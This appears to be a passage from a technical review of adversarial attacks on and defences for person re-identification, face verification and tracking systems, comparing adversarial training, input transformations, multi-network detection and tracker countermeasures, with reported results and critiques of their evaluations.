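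Triplet loss causes another difficulty, because changing one image affects every triplet that contains it. Suppose the margin is 0.3 and an attack leaves the positive at a squared distance of 1.2 from the anchor and the negative at 0.6. The loss is 0.9. A network that maps every image to the same point has a loss of only 0.3, and no attack can raise it, so training may move towards this useless solution. Adding an identity loss discourages this, because such a network cannot tell the training identities apart.

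The people in the test are also new to the network, and the class layer trained alongside the embedding has been removed. Zhou and colleagues suspected that some of the robustness is lost with that layer. They adversarially trained two classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of objects, then froze everything except the class layer and retrained that layer on clean images. Accuracy under attack fell from 54.0% to 50.8% for one network and from 53.1% to 50.2% for the other. Some of the robustness therefore depended on the class layer, but most of it remained in the encoder. The experiment replaced the layer rather than removing it, so it does not measure the effect on distances.

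Bouniot and colleagues' defence partly withstands direct attack, but the furthest-negative attack still removed about three quarters of the better network's clean mAP. The other network was trained only on self-metric attacks, so the furthest-negative attack tested it on an unseen method. Its mAP was 25.9 under the self-metric attack and 11.8 under the furthest-negative attack.

### The 2025 dual-invariant defence

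Zhou and colleagues wanted embeddings that stay stable in two ways: between clean and attacked images, and between people in the training set and new people. They added four components to adversarial training:

1. A diffusion model generates extra images of people who have few photographs or who appear mostly on one camera.
2. The furthest-negative attack alters each training image, and a random rescaling leaves between 0.3 and 1.05 times the original noise. The image's label also shifts slightly towards the person whom the attack imitates.
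3. A second network tries to distinguish embeddings of attacked images from those of clean ones, and the re-ID network learns to prevent this.
4. Each batch is split in two. The network makes a trial update on three quarters of it and checks whether the update also helps on the rest.

Training used attacks with a budget of 5, and the main tests used a budget of 8. The next table gives mAP on Market-1501 for a ResNet-50. Zhou and colleagues took the results for the first three networks from a 2024 paper and trained the last two themselves.

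| Network | Clean | Furthest-negative (used in training) | Self-metric (unseen) | Single-guide (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 78.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Bai and colleagues' retraining | 76.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Bouniot and colleagues' online training | 69.7 | 8.6 | 22.9 | 18.0 |
| Zhou and colleagues' plain online training | 67.2 | 28.4 | 45.4 | 34.0 |
| Dual-invariant defence | 68.5 | 32.0 | 50.1 | 37.6 |

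The "unseen" columns refer to the last three networks. The dual-invariant defence appears to almost quadruple the older method's score under the furthest-negative attack, but Zhou and colleagues' plain version of adversarial training already achieves 85% of that gain. Most of the improvement therefore comes from differences in the training setup, and the four new components add 3.6 points. Halving the batch size from 64 to 32 had an effect of similar size on its own, raising the plain version's score from 28.4 to 30.7. Zhou and colleagues report the best of three runs, so differences of a point or less between components may be due to chance.

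This defence is contained entirely in the network's weights, so a white-box attack on those weights also attacks the defence. This makes these tests much more informative than Bai and colleagues' original ones. However, these tests still use only 16 steps per attack, and the two unseen attacks are closely related to the one used in training. Both were also weaker than the training attack against Bouniot and colleagues' defended networks. Success against them is little evidence that the defence would resist a printed patch or an attempt to imitate a chosen person.

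Zhou and colleagues transferred attacks from six undefended surrogate networks to the defended ResNet-50, and these did little damage. The most effective surrogate, a vision transformer, lowered the ResNet-50's mAP only to 62.6. An informed attacker would train a defended surrogate instead, which the published code makes possible, but the supplement reports no test with one.

Training with the defence took 546 seconds per epoch (one pass through the training data), compared with 329 for plain adversarial training and 21 for ordinary training. The defence also reduced the ResNet-50's clean mAP from 43.0 to 24.0 on CUHK03 and from 48.1 to 23.4 on MSMT17, where the furthest-negative attack left 10.6. An operator with a large, varied camera network would thus lose about half the system's normal accuracy and gain modest protection.

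The defence was weaker still on images from cameras not seen in training. A defended network trained on Market-1501 and tested on DukeMTMC-reID had an mAP of 19.1 on clean images and 6.2 under the furthest-negative attack. When trained on DukeMTMC-reID, the same design scored 55.3 and 26.0.

It is less clear whether adversarial training itself makes this move harder. In *Person Re-identification Method Based on Color Attack and Joint Defence*, Gong, Huang and Chen (2021) found that, in the same direction, Bouniot and colleagues' defence lowered clean mAP from 18.9 to 11.4, while the plain version of Zhou and colleagues' defence raised it slightly, from 15.1 to 16.5. In the opposite direction, both defences lowered it.

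### Defences without adversarial training

Gong and colleagues observed that metric attacks often disrupt colour. They trained a re-ID network on images in which they randomly replaced some colour channels or regions with greyscale or sketch versions. At test time, their system also shrinks each image, enlarges it and shrinks it again, which blurs the noise. On Market-1501, the self-metric attack with a budget of 5 reduced the defended network's mAP to 60.1, compared with 11.1 for their undefended network. The defence lowered mAP on clean images only from 72.2 to 70.3.

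That is about twice the score of Bouniot and colleagues' defence under the same attack, but the evidence is weaker. Under the attack, Gong and colleagues' undefended network scored 11.1 and Bouniot and colleagues' scored 2.3, although both teams used the same budget, step size and number of steps. Gong and colleagues may therefore have used a less effective version of the attack. They also did not report results for the furthest-negative attack.

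Much of the protection depends on the rescaling. In a comparison that also used re-ranking, mAP under the single-guide attack was 28.7 without rescaling and 56.8 with it. Gong and colleagues say that varying the scale at random would protect the system from an attacker who knows about this step, but they give no figures. Such an attacker could average the gradient over many scales, as designers of printed patterns do over many views.

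Simple filters failed even against attacks that weren't designed to defeat them. In a comparison cited by Zhou and colleagues, combining median filtering with a reduction in the number of colour levels left an mAP of 1.3 under the furthest-negative attack. Xia and colleagues' 2026 defence, which denoises and smooths an image encoder, was tested against an attacker who knew how it worked, but it resisted only small changes.

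### Training a face network against patches

*Robust Face Verification via Disentangled Representations* (Arvinte, Tewfik and Vishwanath, 2020) uses an image generator to defend a face verification network against adversarial patches. The generator receives a person's identity separately from everything else in the picture, such as pose, hair and background, so it can draw one person in another's pose.

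This addresses a weakness of ordinary training pairs. If one person faces left and the other faces right, the network can tell them apart by pose and need not learn which facial features remain reliable behind a patch. Arvinte and colleagues use the loss

$$L = \|f(x)-f(y)\|^2 + \max\big(0,\ m-\|f(t)-f(u)\|^2\big).$$

Here $x$ is a photograph of person A, $y$ is the generator's copy of $x$, $t$ is a photograph of person B, and $u$ shows A's face with B's pose and background. The margin $m$ sets how far apart the second pair should be. During training, an attack fills patches at random positions on the two real photographs.

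In the tests, the attacker had the network's weights and the target's photograph. The tests measured impersonation by AUROC, the probability that the system scores a random genuine pair better than a random impostor pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| Training | Clean | Eyeglass frames | Square patch | Patch over the eyes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the generator, no attacks | 0.977 | 0.590 | 0.695 | 0.657 |
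| Real pairs, patches at random positions | 0.886 | 0.704 | 0.700 | 0.571 |
| Real pairs, patches at the most harmful positions | 0.967 | 0.843 | 0.831 | 0.879 |
| With the generator, patches at random positions | 0.978 | 0.868 | 0.850 | 0.893 |

The defence clearly improved on an undefended network, but its lead over an existing method that searches for harmful patch positions was at most 0.025. The test covered only 27 people, so it is uncertain which method is better. The generator's main advantage may be that it shortens the face network's training, which took 11 hours instead of 25, although training the generator took another 14.

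Arvinte and colleagues also checked whether the network merely hid its gradients. In one test, the attack tried to imitate the generator's copy of the target instead of the real photograph, which lowered AUROC only from 0.868 to 0.867. In another, the attack started from pure noise and could still reach the target's embedding, producing images with recognisable eyes and mouths. Both results suggest that the gradients were usable and that the patch attacks were a fair test.

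An AUROC of 0.868 is still poor for access control. If genuine and impostor scores followed normal distributions with equal spread, a threshold that admitted 1% of the attacked impostors would accept only about 23% of genuine users.

Dodging was much harder to detect. At a false positive rate of 5%, the system detected only 25.2% of dodging attempts, while the older defence detected 19.8%. Arvinte and colleagues attribute this difficulty to the attacker's greater freedom. A defended face network may therefore be more useful for unlocking a device than for finding people on a watchlist.

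All these patches were applied digitally to images of 64 by 64 pixels. Arvinte and colleagues tested the network with random noise over the whole face but not with optimised noise, so the results do not extend to the faint perturbations used in most laboratory attacks.

### Detecting attacks by disagreement

An operator can also keep an ordinary re-ID network and try to detect attacked probes. In *Multi-Expert Adversarial Attack Detection in Person Re-identification Using Context Inconsistency*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2021) send each probe to several re-ID networks and compare the top 15 results from each. An attacked probe tends to retrieve images that resemble neither the probe nor one another, and different networks tend to retrieve different images for it.

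With four networks, the detector receives 540 numbers: 60 similarities between the probe and its results, 420 similarities among the results, and 60 measures of how often the networks agree. A small classifier learns to separate clean from attacked probes. On Market-1501, it classified 98.5% of probes correctly against attacks from the mis-ranking generator, with an AUROC of 99.8%. The abstract claims more than 97.5% in every case, but the score was 95.1% when the detector used only one network and that network was not the attack's target.

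The detector also recognised attacks it had not been trained on. After training on one of four standard attacks, it correctly classified between 93.7% and 96.9% of probes when tested on the other three. All four attacks targeted the network's identity predictions, so they are a narrow sample.

Unlike many defences, this one was tested against informed attackers. The first attack added a term that rewards consistent search results. It reduced detection accuracy by 1.3% when the attacker knew only the target network and by 3.5% when the attacker knew all the networks. ROC-AUC stayed above 95%. The second attack was designed to make every network retrieve the same wrong person. It succeeded for 211 of 3,368 probes, and the detector caught 88.6% of those. About 24 probes, or 0.7%, both fooled the networks and escaped detection.

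This is encouraging, but a stronger adaptive attack may exist. The agreement measure counts shared images, so it changes in discrete steps and is difficult to attack with gradients. An attacker could replace the count with a smooth approximation and include the detector's score in the loss. Bai and colleagues' joint attack on three networks shows that one perturbation can disrupt several rankings at once, though the attack did not also have to keep the results consistent.

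Wang and colleagues assume that the gallery contains no adversarial images. They tested patterned clothing by digitally adding the pattern to the probe image only, but a real wearer would also appear with the pattern in gallery images. Those images might then match one another, which would remove the inconsistency that signals an attack.

False alarms would be a problem even without an adaptive attacker. The tests used equal numbers of clean and attacked probes, but if only one search in 10,000 involves an attack and the detector wrongly flags 1.5% of clean probes, an operator would see about 150 false alarms for each real one. The detector can still be useful if an alarm only prompts a search with another frame.

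### Countermeasures for tracking

Wang and colleagues, who attacked trackers by movement alone, argue that defences for object detectors can also weaken the earlier attacks on tracking. This is plausible for attacks that erase or invent bounding boxes, but it does not apply to BankTweak, which leaves the boxes in place, or to their own attack, which uses unaltered video. They describe their countermeasures to identity transfer as only potential.

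| Measure | Evidence | Possible response by an informed attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Looser motion check | Tested against hijacking and false boxes | Plant false embeddings |
| Motion filter that adapts its uncertainty | Part of a tracker that did well in walking trials, but not tested separately | Compute a path against that filter |
| Refusing unfamiliar embeddings | Proposal | Change appearance in small steps |
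| Depth sensors or a second camera | Proposal | Move close to the target in three dimensions |

The looser motion check illustrates why adaptive tests matter: it weakened the older attacks but made attacks on embeddings, such as BankTweak, easier.

In the first step of BankTweak, a meaningless embedding enters the feature bank because its box is in the right place. The tracker could block the published sequence by rejecting any embedding more than a cosine distance of 0.2, or about 37 degrees, from everything already in the bank. However, if two people's embeddings are 90 degrees apart, an attacker could still get from one to the other in three steps of 30 degrees, each small enough to pass the check. Comparing new entries with several older ones would make this harder, but the tracker might then reject genuine new views when a person turns round.

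The evidence for better motion models is indirect. StrongSORT, whose filter adapts its uncertainty, did well in the staged walking trials but not in simulation. It also compares appearance and has further differences from the other trackers, so neither result shows the effect of the filter alone. A proper trial would change only the filter and then compute a new path against the modified tracker.

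Additional sensors could separate people who overlap in the picture but stand several metres apart in depth. Editing the camera's video also would not affect lidar. These sensors might not stop an attacker who walks right beside the target, and they help only if the tracker uses their measurements when it assigns identities.

### From one task to another

None of these re-ID and face defences was tested on a second task. The most promising candidate for reuse is a tracker that contains a re-ID network, because an operator could replace that network with an adversarially trained one. If the tracker crops images the same way as the re-ID system, a given attack should shift each embedding as little as it does in a re-ID search.

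That would not guarantee correct identities. Zhou and colleagues measured how far attacks push correct images down a ranking, while BankTweak has to bring an embedding close to chosen entries in a bank. Imitating a chosen embedding may be harder than avoiding a correct match, so the defence could work better in a tracker than its re-ID scores suggest. But lower clean accuracy could also cause more identity switches even without an attack. A trial would need to run BankTweak against the new network and also count switches in clean video.

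A defended re-ID network is less likely to help with faces, since it is trained on images of whole bodies in which the face fills only a few pixels. The multi-expert detector does not fit face verification either, because comparing two photographs produces no ranked list to check for disagreement. A detector could instead compare the scores that several face networks give the same pair, but this would be a new detector and would need its own adaptive test.
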